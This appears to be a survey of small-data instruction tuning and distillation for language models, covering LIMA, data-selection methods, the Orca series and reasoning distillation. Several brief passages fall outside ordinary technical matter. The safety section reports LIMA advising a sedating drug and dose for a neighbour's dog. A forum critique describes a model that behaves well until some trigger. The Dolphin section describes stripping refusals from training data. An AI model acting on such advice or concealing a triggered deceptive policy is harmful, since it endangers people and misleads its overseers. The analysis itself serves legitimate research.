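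|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca, 65B version | 53 | 21 | 26 |
| text-davinci-003 | 44 | 21 | 35 |
| Google's Bard | 33 | 25 | 42 |
| Anthropic's Claude | 24 | 22 | 54 |
| GPT-4 | 18 | 25 | 57 |

The comparison with Alpaca is the most informative because Zhou and colleagues trained that version of Alpaca themselves, from the same base model as LIMA. LIMA did better with a thousand examples than Alpaca did with 52,000. However, besides being fewer and more carefully chosen, LIMA's answers are longer, and evaluators may have liked the extra detail.

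The other four models had different base models and training, so differences in their results could have several causes. LIMA also led text-davinci-003 by only about 132 prompts to 105, and two equally good models would produce a gap that large nearly 10% of the time. When GPT-4 judged the answers instead of crowd workers, it ranked the five comparisons in nearly the same order and chose LIMA's answer over its own on 19% of prompts.

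The researchers also rated 50 of LIMA's answers on their own merits. They judged half excellent and another 38% acceptable, so 88% met the requirements of the prompt. Most of those prompts resembled some training example in format. On 20 prompts unlike any training example in format, such as a request for a stand-up comedy routine, 45% of the answers were excellent and 20% failed. With so few prompts, these results are consistent with little or no loss of quality on unfamiliar tasks.

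The safety test used 30 sensitive prompts. LIMA answered 24 of them safely, but only 6 of the 10 with malicious intent. It refused to give a celebrity's address. When a user wanted to quiet a neighbour's dog by slipping something into its food, LIMA recommended a sedating drug and began to explain the dose. Thirteen training examples had taught it to refuse some openly harmful requests, but it did worse when the harmful purpose was implicit.

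### Diversity, quality and quantity

To find out which properties of the data mattered, the researchers fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on different sets of 2,000 examples. ChatGPT rated the answers for helpfulness from 1 to 6. The average rating was 3.83 with filtered Stack Exchange data, 3.33 with unfiltered Stack Exchange data, and 3.49 with wikiHow data.

LIMA attributes the difference between the two Stack Exchange sets to quality, and the difference between Stack Exchange and wikiHow to diversity, since every wikiHow request is a "how to" question. Neither comparison isolates the proposed cause. The filter requires a minimum length and an impersonal style as well as a high score, and Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the two websites differ in other ways.

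Increasing the filtered Stack Exchange data from 2,000 examples to 32,000 brought no improvement. All the extra examples came from the same source, though, and adding data of one kind may stop helping long before adding data in general does. In their work on instruction backtranslation, Li and colleagues found that win rates kept rising as they added well-selected pairs.

Every conversation in LIMA's original training set was a single exchange. In ten live conversations, the model referred back to earlier messages surprisingly well, but in six of them it failed to follow the user within three exchanges. The researchers then added 30 dialogues, 10 of their own and 20 adapted from Stack Exchange comments, and retrained from the base model. The share of excellent replies rose from 45% to 76%, and failures fell from 15 in 42 replies to 1 in 46.

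### The superficial alignment hypothesis

Zhou and colleagues used these results to argue for the "superficial alignment hypothesis". Under this hypothesis, a model learns almost all of its knowledge and capabilities during pretraining, and alignment teaches it "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". If so, they reason, a fairly small set of examples should be enough to tune a base model.

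The experiments mostly test that consequence. The dialogues are the best evidence for the hypothesis itself, because 30 examples seem far too few to teach conversation to a model that had no ability to converse. The finding that adding more examples didn't improve the answers also fits the hypothesis. The preference scores are weaker evidence, because evaluators comparing two answers reward presentation as well as knowledge, and success with a small dataset doesn't show that a larger or different one would add no new ability. LIMA's losses to GPT-4 are equally ambiguous, since GPT-4 had both a stronger base model and more post-training. Later researchers tested the hypothesis more directly, and others applied the same approach to reasoning with the small datasets s1 and LIMO.

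### The LessWrong critique

*MetaAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong with the subtitle "less is less for alignment", called the LIMA paper misleading.

The post objects to the headline claim that LIMA's answers were equal to or better than GPT-4's in 43% of cases. That figure counts every tie in LIMA's favour. Counted the same way, GPT-4's figure would be 82%, and a "tie" meant only that neither answer was significantly better. The post estimates what evaluators would have chosen without the option of a tie, assuming that preferences follow a normal distribution and that ties fall in a band around zero. On that basis, LIMA would win 29% of comparisons with GPT-4, 34% with Claude, 45% with Bard and 54% with text-davinci-003. The objection is sound, but it concerns how the results are described and does not weaken the comparison with Alpaca.

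Another complaint is that the paper reports no results on standard benchmarks. According to the post, users care whether a chatbot can pass a law exam or write working code, and preferences on 300 prompts are a poor substitute. One commenter replied that alignment training was unlikely to improve scores on capability tests such as MMLU. Another thought human evaluation was better than most benchmarks, because test questions leak into training data and many tests have design flaws. The same commenter added that GPT-4 was a very demanding comparison because it was the best model available.

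Liu and colleagues later ran some of the missing benchmarks, comparing a LLaMA model trained on LIMA's data with one trained on 10,000 examples drawn at random from a pool of mostly ChatGPT-written data. The model trained on LIMA's data scored higher on MMLU (49.6 to 47.4) but much lower on TruthfulQA (46.2 to 57.4), which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods. On MT-Bench, whose multi-turn questions LIMA's data does not cover, it scored 4.29, against 5.84 for a model trained on 6,000 random examples.

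The base model also strongly affects the results. Zhao and colleagues, who tested training on the longest answers, also fine-tuned two models on LIMA's data. Llama 2 7B scored 3.95 on MT-Bench and Mistral 7B scored 6.18. They left HellaSwag, a test of common sense, out of their evaluation because some of its questions also appear in LIMA's training set.

On safety, the post objects that the researchers wrote most of the sensitive prompts themselves and tried them only on LIMA. If researchers can't get harmful answers from their own system, that is little evidence that others couldn't. Running the same 30 prompts on the other chatbots would have taken a few hours and provided a baseline for the 80% figure. The post adds that developers use RLHF largely to make harmful answers rare, and an average preference score does not measure how rare they are.

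The post's last argument is theoretical. A base model has learned to continue text by many kinds of writers, including dishonest and malicious ones. A helpful writer could have produced a given set of good answers, but so could a deceptive one who behaves well until some trigger, so fine-tuning on those answers cannot rule out the deceptive writer. The post suggests that RLHF and Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of training on a model's own feedback, could avoid this problem because they do more than train the model to predict text.

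A commenter objected that the hypothesis never implied that bad answers would be eliminated. The post's author replied that the post disputed the claim that a small dataset can "sufficiently" tune a model, and conceded that the paper does not define "sufficiently". If 80% safe answers are sufficient, the post's argument fails. Another commenter distinguished a model that gives good answers 99.7% of the time from one that has a 99.7% chance of being safe on every possible input, and objected to calling both "aligned".

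The theoretical argument is right about a limit of the loss L, but it applies to 52,000 examples as much as to 1,000. RLHF also uses a finite set of prompts, so a model that behaved well on all of them and badly elsewhere would earn full reward. The post includes no experiment showing that RLHF does better here.

### Choosing examples automatically

Zhou and colleagues admitted that writing and choosing such examples takes much effort and is hard to scale. Several groups automated the work.

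*AlpaGasus* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2023) used ChatGPT to rate the accuracy of every answer in Alpaca's dataset from 0 to 5, and kept the 9,229 of 52,002 examples that scored at least 4.5. Training a 7-billion-parameter model on them took 14 minutes instead of 80. Three people then compared answers to 160 prompts from 13-billion-parameter models trained on the filtered and full datasets. The majority preferred the filtered-data model's answer on 63 prompts and the full-data model's on 33. On MMLU, though, the filtered-data model scored 46.1 and the full-data model 47.9. A model trained on 9,000 random examples scored 45.0, so selection recovered only part of the performance lost by training on less data.

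DEITA, the method of Liu and colleagues, combines three criteria. The complexity scorer that they trained on WizardLM-style rewrites gives each instruction a score c. Their quality scorer gives each answer a score q, which it learned from answers that ChatGPT had made progressively more helpful, relevant, deep, creative and detailed. An example's total score is

s = q × c

The software scores each turn of a conversation and adds the results, which favours long conversations. It then sorts the pool by s and goes down the list, comparing each candidate's internal representation, computed by a 13-billion-parameter LLaMA, with those of the examples it has already chosen. It adds the candidate if the cosine similarity to the nearest one is below 0.9 and skips it otherwise. The rule makes sense only if this quantity is a similarity, although the paper calls it a distance.

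Suppose a request to plan a rail journey through Italy has c = 5 and q = 4, for a score of 20. The same request about Spain scores 19, but the software skips it because its similarity to the first is 0.95. A tax question with c = 3 and q = 5 scores only 15, but the software selects it because it resembles nothing chosen so far.

Mistral 7B scored 7.22 on MT-Bench after fine-tuning on 6,000 examples that DEITA selected from a pool of 300,000, compared with 5.89 after fine-tuning on 10,000 random examples. In tests on LLaMA, 3,000 selected examples did about as well as the full pool, and performance eventually fell as the selection grew. DEITA's scorers were trained on ChatGPT output and GPT-4 judged the MT-Bench answers, so both may favor detailed answers. On four multiple-choice benchmarks, the gain over random selection was smaller, between 1.4 and 4.1 points depending on the base model.

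Keeping only the longest answers is a much simpler rule that competes with these methods. Zhao and colleagues found that, with GPT-4 as judge, Llama 2 7B trained on the 1,000 longest Alpaca answers beat the same model trained on LIMA's data in 46% of comparisons and lost in 28%. Length alone does not explain the result, because LIMA's training answers are more than twice as long as the Alpaca ones and the two models wrote answers of similar length. ChatGPT scored most of the longest Alpaca answers 3.5 out of 5, too low to pass the AlpaGasus filter. Training on those 1,000 answers instead of the full Alpaca dataset raised the win rate on AlpacaEval 2 by less than half a percentage point, to 3.2%. Having GPT-3.5 rewrite them raised it to 6.0%.

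Other methods start from the task that the model will have to do. Xia, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *LESS*, look for examples whose effect on the model would also reduce its loss on a few samples of the target task. They first train the model briefly on a random 5% of the pool, for four passes. The score of a candidate z for a target sample z′ is

Inf(z, z′) = Σᵢ ηᵢ cos(∇ℓ(z′; θᵢ), Γ(z; θᵢ))

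Here θᵢ is the model after pass i, ηᵢ is the learning rate, ∇ℓ is the gradient of the loss on the target sample, and Γ is the direction in which the optimiser would adjust the parameters when training on z. The cosine is 1 when the two directions match, and a training step on z then also lowers the loss on z′. A plain product of the two vectors would favour short answers because they tend to have larger gradients.

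For a Bengali question about a passage, the data selection method LESS picked an English example of the same kind of task, while two simpler methods picked unrelated tasks in Bengali. Llama 2 7B scored 50.2 on MMLU when fine-tuned on the top 5% of 270,000 examples, compared with 46.5 for a random 5% and 51.6 for the full set. Mistral 7B scored higher with the selected data than with the full set on all three benchmarks. Computing the gradients took 48 hours on one GPU.

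### Tests against random selection

A fair test of data selection compares the chosen subset with a random subset of the same size. Many papers compare it with the full dataset instead, which can mislead because a random subset sometimes beats the full dataset too. In *Instruction Data Selection via Answer Divergence* (2026), 10,000 random examples beat the full pool on all three datasets when the model was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, but lost on all three when it was Llama 3 8B Instruct. *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026) reports that its selected subsets beat full-data training, but part of that gain may come simply from using less data.

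Many methods do badly on that test. *Rethinking Data Selection at Scale* (2024) compared several methods with five random draws of 10,000 examples from large, varied pools, and no method consistently beat the random draws by more than one percentage point. Ivison, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used a larger pool, of 5.8 million examples, in *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning*. The table gives Llama 2 7B's average score on seven benchmarks. The researchers chose a separate training set for each benchmark in the first two columns and a single set for all seven in the last.

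| Selection method | 10,000 of 200,000 | 10,000 of 5.8 million | 326,000 of 5.8 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, equal amounts from each source | 42.2 | 41.1 | 47.5 |
| Highest loss under the base model | 34.2 | 30.4 | 36.6 |
| IFD | 38.7 | 35.8 | 35.7 |
| LESS | 44.2 | not run | not run |
| Similarity to target samples, GTR model | 42.1 | 46.4 | 48.0 |
| RDS+ | 46.4 | 50.5 | 50.9 |

IFD divides the loss on an answer by the loss on the same answer without its instruction, and favours examples where the instruction does little to help the model predict the answer. Like the highest-loss rule, it did worse with more data to choose from, probably because a larger pool contains more odd examples with extreme scores. RDS+ takes a weighted average of the model's internal states for each candidate and compares it with the same average for samples of the target task. Xia and colleagues had found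 that a similar method did worse than random selection, but they used only the state at the last token.

RDS+ has an advantage over random selection because it starts with samples resembling the test questions. Ivison and colleagues also tried it with samples from Arena Hard, a set of difficult user requests unrelated to most of the benchmarks. That worked nearly as well on this pool, scoring 50.4. On the newer Tülu 3 data, however, RDS+ scored 67.3 with the Arena Hard samples, compared with 74.7 for random selection and 76.1 for RDS+ with samples resembling the test questions. RDS+ also has to process the whole pool, and the extra computation was worthwhile only for selections of roughly 326,000 examples or more.

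Later results are mixed. *H-MSAE* (2026) selected 50,000 of Tülu 3's 939,000 examples for broad coverage of concepts. This selection beat both random selection and the full set at three model sizes, with larger gains in subjective evaluations than on objective benchmarks. *Rethinking Data Selection* (2026) tested five measures of difficulty on question-answering datasets, and random selection often beat them. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) predicted that selecting reasoning traces for their structure would yield a gain of more than two points. The 15,607 selected traces scored 69.5, compared with 69.0 for random traces and 69.5 for all 62,562.

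How much selection helps depends partly on the pool. Alpaca's data contains many wrong answers, and *Importance-Aware Data Selection for Efficient LLM Instruction Tuning* (2025) found that random subsets of it always did worse than the full dataset, while its own selections did better. Later pools have fewer errors to remove. The benefit also depends on how closely the pool matches the target. *Train on Validation (ToV)* (2025) reduced the loss on target examples more than random selection did, but only slightly more when the pool and target came from the same source, where a random sample already resembles the target. *LASER* (2025) outperformed competing methods in almost every setting but found no significant gain when two of its seven categories dominated the pool.

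## Orca and its successors: training on a stronger model's explanations

In June 2023, Subhabrata Mukherjee and colleagues at Microsoft published Orca, a version of the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA fine-tuned on millions of examples in which a stronger teacher model explained its answers. The selection methods that followed LIMA had instead looked for the best examples in an existing pool. The explanations were meant to address a weakness of earlier instruction datasets, in which many answers gave little more than a result. A student model trained on such answers can learn what a good answer looks like without learning how to reach one, as critics of imitation had recently said of models such as Vicuna.

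### Explanation tuning

GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, includes this one: Jack drives 150 miles to a museum at 75 miles an hour, stays six hours and drives home at the same speed. How long is he away? A teacher could answer in either of these ways.

| Kind of answer | What the student learns to write |
|---|---|
| Short | 10 hours |
| Explained | The drive there takes 150 ÷ 75 = 2 hours, and the drive back takes another 2. With 6 hours at the museum, Jack is away for 2 + 2 + 6 = 10 hours. |

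With the short answer, the training loss covers only a few tokens, and the student has to compute the whole solution before it writes "10". The explanation extends the loss to every intermediate result, each of which follows from text already written. The student can then use the same approach on new questions. A model does a roughly fixed amount of computation per token, so writing out the steps gives it more computation before it writes the answer.

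Mitra, Del Corro and colleagues (2023) call this method explanation tuning in *Orca 2*. The queries came from an enlarged FLAN collection, which adds the T0 tasks, Super-NaturalInstructions and some worked reasoning problems to the original FLAN tasks. The researchers wrote 16 general system messages, such as an instruction to think step by step or to give a detailed answer, and sent the teacher each query with one of these messages. The student learns to predict the teacher's answer from the system message and the query. Capable teachers answer differently under different messages, so M kinds of question and N messages can produce up to M × N kinds of answer.

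Mukherjee and colleagues trained Orca first on about five million answers from ChatGPT and then on about one million from GPT-4. They used ChatGPT as an intermediate teacher because a small student may learn better from a moderately stronger model before it moves on to a much stronger one, and because ChatGPT was cheaper and faster to query than GPT-4.

To test this choice, they trained another model on GPT-4's million answers alone. It scored about 37 on AGIEval, a collection of questions from exams such as the SAT and the LSAT, while the full Orca scored about 42. The extra stage helped, but it also made the training data six times larger, so the experiment can't show whether the order mattered or whether five million more answers from GPT-4 would have helped more.

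The table gives Orca's original results on AGIEval and on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 23 difficult tasks that mostly need several steps of reasoning.

| Model | BIG-Bench Hard | AGIEval |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 13B | 23.3 | 29.3 |
| Orca 13B | 49.7 | 41.7 |
| ChatGPT | 48.9 | 47.2 |
| GPT-4 | 67.4 | 62.0 |

*A Survey on Symbolic Knowledge Distillation of Large Language Models* (Acharya, Velasquez and Song, 2024) reports that Orca improved on Vicuna by more than 100% on BIG-Bench Hard and 42% on AGIEval, and matched ChatGPT on BIG-Bench Hard. But when Microsoft reran the tests for *Orca 2*, Orca averaged 47.8 on BIG-Bench Hard to ChatGPT's 55.4, and 45.7 on AGIEval to ChatGPT's 53.1. Changes in ChatGPT and in the prompts may both have contributed to the different result.

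The reruns also show that Orca's gains were uneven. Orca beat a 13-billion-parameter WizardLM by more than seven points on AGIEval, even though WizardLM was built on the newer Llama 2. On GSM8K, however, WizardLM scored 48.6 and Orca 26.5. WizardLM's training data evidently helped more with arithmetic than Orca's explanations did.

### OpenOrca and Dolphin

Microsoft did not release Orca's training data with the paper, so volunteers rebuilt it as OpenOrca. The dataset's card on Hugging Face lists about one million answers from GPT-4 and 3.2 million from GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT. The paper reported using 150,000 queries from FLAN's worked reasoning problems, but the volunteers found only about 75,000. The published copies of the FLAN data they used also lacked some of the other queries. In all, they had about 1.5 million fewer examples than Microsoft.

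The OpenOrca team's first model used less than a tenth of the dataset and cost under $200 to train. By their estimate, it achieved about 60% of the improvement Microsoft had reported for Orca. They say a later 13-billion-parameter model, made with the OpenChat project, surpassed Orca's published performance. These are the developers' own comparisons, but they make it unlikely that Orca's results depended on an undisclosed part of Microsoft's process.

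Hartford's *Dolphin* describes a second reconstruction of Orca's data, with about a million answers from GPT-4 and 3.5 million from GPT-3.5. Hartford's group removed duplicates, then removed refusals and other signs of the teacher models' safety training so that users could add their own safety training.

### Orca 2: a strategy for each task

Asking a model to think step by step does not always produce a good explanation. *Orca 2* gives the example of a puzzle in which GPT-4 had to put five sentences about a policeman named Bruce in order. The correct order is 42351. Without special instructions, GPT-4 answered 43152. When told to reason step by step, it wrote out some steps and answered 43521, which was also wrong. When told to answer and then explain, it gave 43152 again, and then wrote an explanation that put the sentences in the right order, too late to affect the answer.

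GPT-4 succeeded only with a system message written for this kind of task, which told it to identify the theme, look for causes and effects, find a possible opening sentence, and then arrange the rest. Mitra and colleagues concluded that the best strategy depends on both the task and the model. GPT-4 may be able to directly answer a question that a small student model needs to work through.

They built the Orca 2 data in four steps:

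1. They sorted 1,448 FLAN tasks by hand into 23 categories and 126 subcategories.
2. They chose a strategy for each kind of task, guided by how well the first Orca did on it. One strategy was to answer directly, another to recall relevant facts first, and another to reason step by step.
3. They wrote detailed system messages that made the teacher follow the chosen strategy.
4. Before training the student, they replaced the detailed message with a generic one that asked only for a careful, helpful assistant.

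The last step, prompt erasing, removes the detailed message from the training data. If the message stayed, the student could learn to follow a strategy only when someone described it. Without the message, the student can predict the teacher's answer well only by recognising from the task itself which strategy the teacher used.

The new dataset has about 817,000 examples, including 160,000 mathematics problems. Training began with one pass through FLAN's original short answers, continued with three passes through the first Orca's ChatGPT data, and ended with four passes through all the GPT-4 data. For the 13-billion-parameter model, this took about 80 hours on 32 GPUs.

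On six reasoning benchmarks, the average score of the 13-billion-parameter Orca 2 was 48% higher than that of Meta's Llama 2 chat model and 28% higher than that of WizardLM, both the same size and built on the same base model. The comparison exaggerates these gains for two reasons. Orca 2 had trained on questions from the training sets of three of the six benchmarks, including GSM8K, and the other models often failed to answer in a form that the scoring software could read. For example, WizardLM scored 0% on a test of formal fallacies with two possible answers, where guessing would give about 50%.

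The effect of the new strategies is clearer on benchmarks that Orca 2 was not trained on. It scored 2.3 points higher than the first Orca on BIG-Bench Hard and 4.2 higher on AGIEval, but 3.3 lower on a test of counterfactual reasoning. Some of the gains may come from switching the base model from LLaMA to Llama 2.

More reasoning was also sometimes harmful. With the generic "cautious" system message at test time, the 13-billion-parameter model's rate of unsupported statements in summaries rose from 11% to 29%, as judged by GPT-4. The added statements were often true but went beyond the source text. Mitra and colleagues warn that this kind of training does not necessarily teach new knowledge, and recommend giving a small model the facts it needs in the prompt.

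### AgentInstruct

FLAN's queries come from academic datasets, so the first two Orcas were trained mainly on the tasks in those datasets. *AgentInstruct* (Mitra, Del Corro and colleagues, 2024) replaced these queries with ones that GPT-4 wrote from raw documents and code. It used "agents", meaning copies of a language model with different instructions and, in some cases, tools such as a search engine or a calculator.

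The process has three stages, which one published example applies to a web article about uric acid. First, an agent rewrites the article as a short argument that high uric acid may increase the risk of heart disease. Second, another agent, one of many for different types of reading question, writes a question asking which of five statements would most strengthen that argument. Third, one agent suggests ways to make the question harder, and another carries them out by adding a tempting wrong option. The researchers built similar processes for 17 skills, including coding, text editing and tool use, and generated about 22 million examples.

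Orca 3 is Mistral 7B fine-tuned on new examples and 3.8 million older ones, most of them from the Orca projects. Orca 2.5 has the same base but was fine-tuned only on the older examples.

| Benchmark | Mistral 7B Instruct | Orca 2.5 | Orca 3 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGIEval | 40.5 | 42.7 | 56.8 | 62.0 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 44.7 | 48.6 | 61.8 | 76.1 |
| GSM8K | 54.1 | 74.3 | 83.1 | 86.9 |
| MMLU | 58.6 | 60.3 | 70.0 | 67.1 |
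| GPQA | 29.5 | 27.7 | 28.1 | 33.9 |
| IFEval | 48.6 | 45.3 | 49.5 | 79.3 |

The paper's headline figures compare Orca 3 with Mistral's own instruct model, but Orca 2.5 is the better comparison because it isolates the effect of the new data. The gains over Orca 2.5 are large, at 14 points on AGIEval and 13 on BIG-Bench Hard, and the researchers used no benchmark questions to generate the new examples. On GPQA, a set of very hard science questions with four options each, none of the 7-billion-parameter models did much better than guessing. Training on millions of examples from GPT-4 did not change that, though GPT-4 itself did not score much higher.

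The MMLU row does not show that Orca 3 overtook its teacher, GPT-4. It puts Orca 3 ahead, but the same group had measured GPT-4 at 80.6 on MMLU for *Orca 2*, and differences in prompts and answer extraction can evidently move a score by more than ten points.

### Students of DeepSeek-R1

The explanations in Orca's data are a few sentences or paragraphs long. The reasoning models of 2024 and 2025 write much longer ones, in which they try an approach, check it and sometimes start again. DeepSeek produced this behaviour through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that an experimental version, R1-Zero, learned it without worked examples. During training, R1-Zero's score on the 2024 AIME mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and its reasoning traces grew to hundreds or thousands of tokens.

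DeepSeek then used the finished R1 as a teacher, fine-tuning smaller models on about 800,000 examples curated with R1, according to the review *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026). The smaller models included Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters and an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. DeepSeek trained them with ordinary instruction tuning on very long answers and did not apply reinforcement learning to them.

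For comparison, DeepSeek applied large-scale reinforcement learning directly to the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model. The resulting model scored 47.0% on AIME 2024, while the same base model trained on R1's outputs scored 72.6%. The model trained on R1's outputs also scored higher on MATH-500, a sample of competition problems (94.3% to 91.6%), and on GPQA Diamond, the hardest part of GPQA (62.1% to 55.0%).

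The difference is consistent with how the two methods work. For each question, DeepSeek's reinforcement learning generates 16 answers and compares each one's reward with the group average, so the model learns nothing from a question when all 16 are wrong. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time will get at least one correct answer in only 15% of groups. A large base model succeeds more often and so learns faster. In distillation, the student learns from complete solutions, including ones it would almost never have found itself.

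The comparison leaves out the cost of making the teacher. It also doesn't rule out that small models benefit from reinforcement learning, which developers can apply after distillation.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) examined whether distillation gives a model new abilities. It used a measure called pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem is right. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, then

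pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A model that solves a problem 2% of the time has a pass@1 of 2% but a pass@256 of 99.4%. Pass@1 measures reliability, while pass@k for a large k comes closer to measuring which problems the model can solve at all. In the paper's tests, reinforcement learning made models more reliable but didn't expand the set of problems they could solve. The 7-billion-parameter student of R1, by contrast, beat its base model at every k, and the paper attributes this to new reasoning patterns learned from the teacher.

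### s1 and LIMO

Two papers from early 2025 suggested that distillation might not need much data, which would be surprising if it brings in new abilities. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 1,000 questions with reasoning traces from Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking. Training took 26 minutes on 16 GPUs, or about 7 GPU-hours, compared with about 30,000 GPU-hours for Orca 3, which used older GPUs.

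The researchers began with 59,029 questions from 16 sources, mostly mathematics competitions but also law exams, science olympiads and Stanford's doctoral exams in probability. After removing badly formatted questions, they discarded every question that either of two Qwen models could already solve, which left 24,496. They filled most of the final set by repeatedly picking a subject at random and then a question from it, favoring questions with long traces. The final set covered 50 subjects. They did not require Gemini's answers to be correct, and only 53.6% were.

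A method called budget forcing makes the trained model think for longer. When the model tries to end its reasoning, the software blocks the end marker and adds "Wait". In the paper's example, the model first counts two r's in "raspberry", then rereads the word after the added "Wait" and finds the third.

*LIMO* (2025), whose name echoes LIMA's, trained the same Qwen model on 817 examples with detailed solutions. The table compares 32-billion-parameter models, all from the Qwen2.5 family. Bespoke-32B, another open project, used R1 as its teacher.

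| Model | Reasoning examples | AIME 2024 (%) | MATH-500 (%) | GPQA Diamond (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | none added | 26.7 | 84.0 | 49.0 |
| s1 | 1,000 | 50.0 | 92.6 | 56.6 |
| s1 with budget forcing | 1,000 | 56.7 | 93.0 | 59.6 |
| LIMO | 817 | 57.1 | 94.8 | not compared |
| Bespoke-32B | 17,000 | 63.3 | 93.0 | 58.1 |
| DeepSeek's R1 student | 800,000 | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |

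The 2024 AIME has only 30 problems, so the gain from budget forcing amounts to two more correct answers. The gain from training, from 8 correct answers to 15, is harder to attribute to chance, and scores on the other two benchmarks also rose. More computation alone does not explain that gain. Muennighoff and colleagues sampled up to 64 answers per question from the Qwen model without this training and took the most common one, but it still scored lower than the trained version.

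The choice of examples mattered more here than in most tests of data selection. Models trained on 1,000 random examples, the 1,000 longest traces, or 1,000 examples chosen only for diversity did about 30% worse on AIME, on average, than the model trained on the selected thousand. Training on all 59,000 examples brought no substantial gain over that selection.

*LIMO* proposes, based on such results, that a few well-chosen examples can activate sophisticated reasoning if pretraining has supplied the knowledge and the examples show the model how to reason with it at length. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026), which discusses the s1 experiments, likewise concludes that the ability to reason is latent in the pretrained weights. This idea is LIMA's hypothesis applied to reasoning. The evidence comes mainly from mathematics and science questions, so it doesn't support LIMO's claim that the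 principle could hold for any reasoning ability, however complex.

### OpenThoughts and the value of more data

The OpenThoughts project, a collaboration of university and industry researchers, found that accuracy kept rising as it added training data. In June 2025, after more than a thousand experiments on how to build a reasoning dataset, it released 1.2 million traces in mathematics, code and science, generated by Alibaba's reasoning model QwQ-32B. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model trained on the full set scored 53% on the 2025 AIME, compared with 38% for the model of the same size that DeepSeek trained on R1's outputs.

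The results conflict less than they seem to, because a small dataset can provide half of the total gain while a large one still produces a much better model. In the table above, the first thousand examples raised the AIME score by 23 points. Going from one thousand to 800,000 added about another 23, or a little over two points each time the amount of data doubled. Different teachers complicate this estimate, since s1 learned from Gemini and DeepSeek's student learned from R1. The gain from Bespoke-32B, which also learned from R1, to DeepSeek's student was just under two points per doubling.

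The s1 researchers found that 59,000 examples did little better than 1,000, which seems to contradict this. But they built the small set by removing questions that Qwen could already solve, so more than half of the examples they left out were easy or badly formatted. Their test therefore doesn't show the effect of adding only hard questions. OpenThoughts also enlarged its dataset by collecting 16 solutions to each question, so its 1.2 million traces cover only about 75,000 questions.

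The student's size probably matters too. OpenThoughts trained a model with 7 billion parameters, while s1 and LIMO trained models with 32 billion. A larger model can already solve more problems some of the time, so it needs fewer examples to start solving them reliably.

The base model's earlier training data may be the most important factor, and it is the hardest to measure. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct could solve 84% of MATH-500 before either project fine-tuned it, so its training data clearly included a great deal of mathematics. *LIMO* tested the effect of earlier training by fine-tuning an older Qwen1.5 model of the same size on the same examples, and that model scored only about 10% on AIME. The two models have similar architectures, so most of the difference must come from their earlier training.

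Alibaba has not published Qwen2.5's training data, but it probably contained many ordinary step-by-step solutions and few long reasoning traces with repeated checking and changes of approach. Qwen2.5 was released in September 2024, the same month as OpenAI's o1-preview, the first widely used model to write such traces. If the data did contain few of them, fine-tuning on the s1 and LIMO datasets taught Qwen2.5 to combine steps it already knew into a longer search. Later base models may have been pretrained on many long traces, in which case training on a thousand more would show even less about what fine-tuning can teach.

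The wrong answers in s1's data support this interpretation. If the model had mainly been learning mathematics from the traces, training it on hundreds of wrong solutions should have hurt it more. OpenThoughts likewise found that removing traces with wrong answers did not help. Self-Instruct's faulty examples probably helped for much the same reason.

Still, reasoning seems to involve more than a change of style. In *What makes Reasoning Models Different*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) checked, for each token in answers from DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter student, whether a small non-reasoning Qwen model would have chosen the same one. The two models differed most at the beginnings of sentences, on words such as "wait", "perhaps" and "alternatively". Within a sentence, the rate of disagreement fell from about 40% to 15% or less. Once the larger model had begun a sentence, the smaller one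 could usually continue it in the same way.

Over a whole answer, however, disagreement fell to about 20% and then rose to around 30%. Disagreement between an ordinary instruct model and its base model fell and stayed low. The difference in size does not explain the rise, since a small reasoning model agreed closely with the large one throughout. A word like "wait" is partly a matter of style, but in a reasoning trace it also determines what the model does next.

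The pass@k result applies to a student trained on 800,000 examples, so it doesn't contradict the view that a thousand examples mainly draw out abilities the model already has. Larger datasets may also teach methods that the base model would rarely or never have used.

### On-policy distillation

In all these methods, the student learns from text that the teacher wrote, but when it answers a question, it has to continue from its own text, including its mistakes. An error in the third line of a solution, for example, may lead to a situation that never came up in the teacher's traces. Longer traces create more chances for this to happen.

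On-policy distillation deals with the problem by having the student write and the teacher mark. The student generates an answer y to a prompt x, and the teacher reads it and computes how likely it would have been to choose each token itself. *Muted Distillation* (2026) gives the score for the token at position t as

Aₜ = log p_T(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) − log p_S(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

where p_T and p_S are the teacher's and the student's probabilities. If the student gave a token a probability of 0.6 and the teacher gives it 0.06, the score is −2.30, and training makes the token less likely. If the student gave it 0.2 and the teacher gives it 0.8, the score is +1.39, and training makes it more likely. The student then writes new answers, and the process repeats.

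Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards also trains the model on its own answers, but it gives a trace of 5,000 tokens a single reward for the final result. Here the teacher scores each of the 5,000 tokens, so the student can learn which steps went wrong. But the teacher's scores don't guarantee correctness, and a student trained only this way learns to write what the teacher would write, including the teacher's errors.

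On average, these scores minimise a quantity called the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence,

Σᵥ p_S(v) log [p_S(v) / p_T(v)]

where the sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary. Ordinary distillation, such as Gemma 2's, minimises the forward version, in which p_S and p_T change places. The choice matters when a student is too small to copy everything the teacher does. Suppose that a teacher divides nearly all its probability equally between two good ways to begin a proof, and gives a bad one 0.1%. One student always uses the first good way. Another uses each good way 40% of the time and the bad one 20% of the time. The reverse divergence is 0.69 for the first student and 0.88 for the second, so it favours the student that does one thing well. The forward divergence is infinite for the first student, because it never uses the second good way, and only 0.22 for the second.

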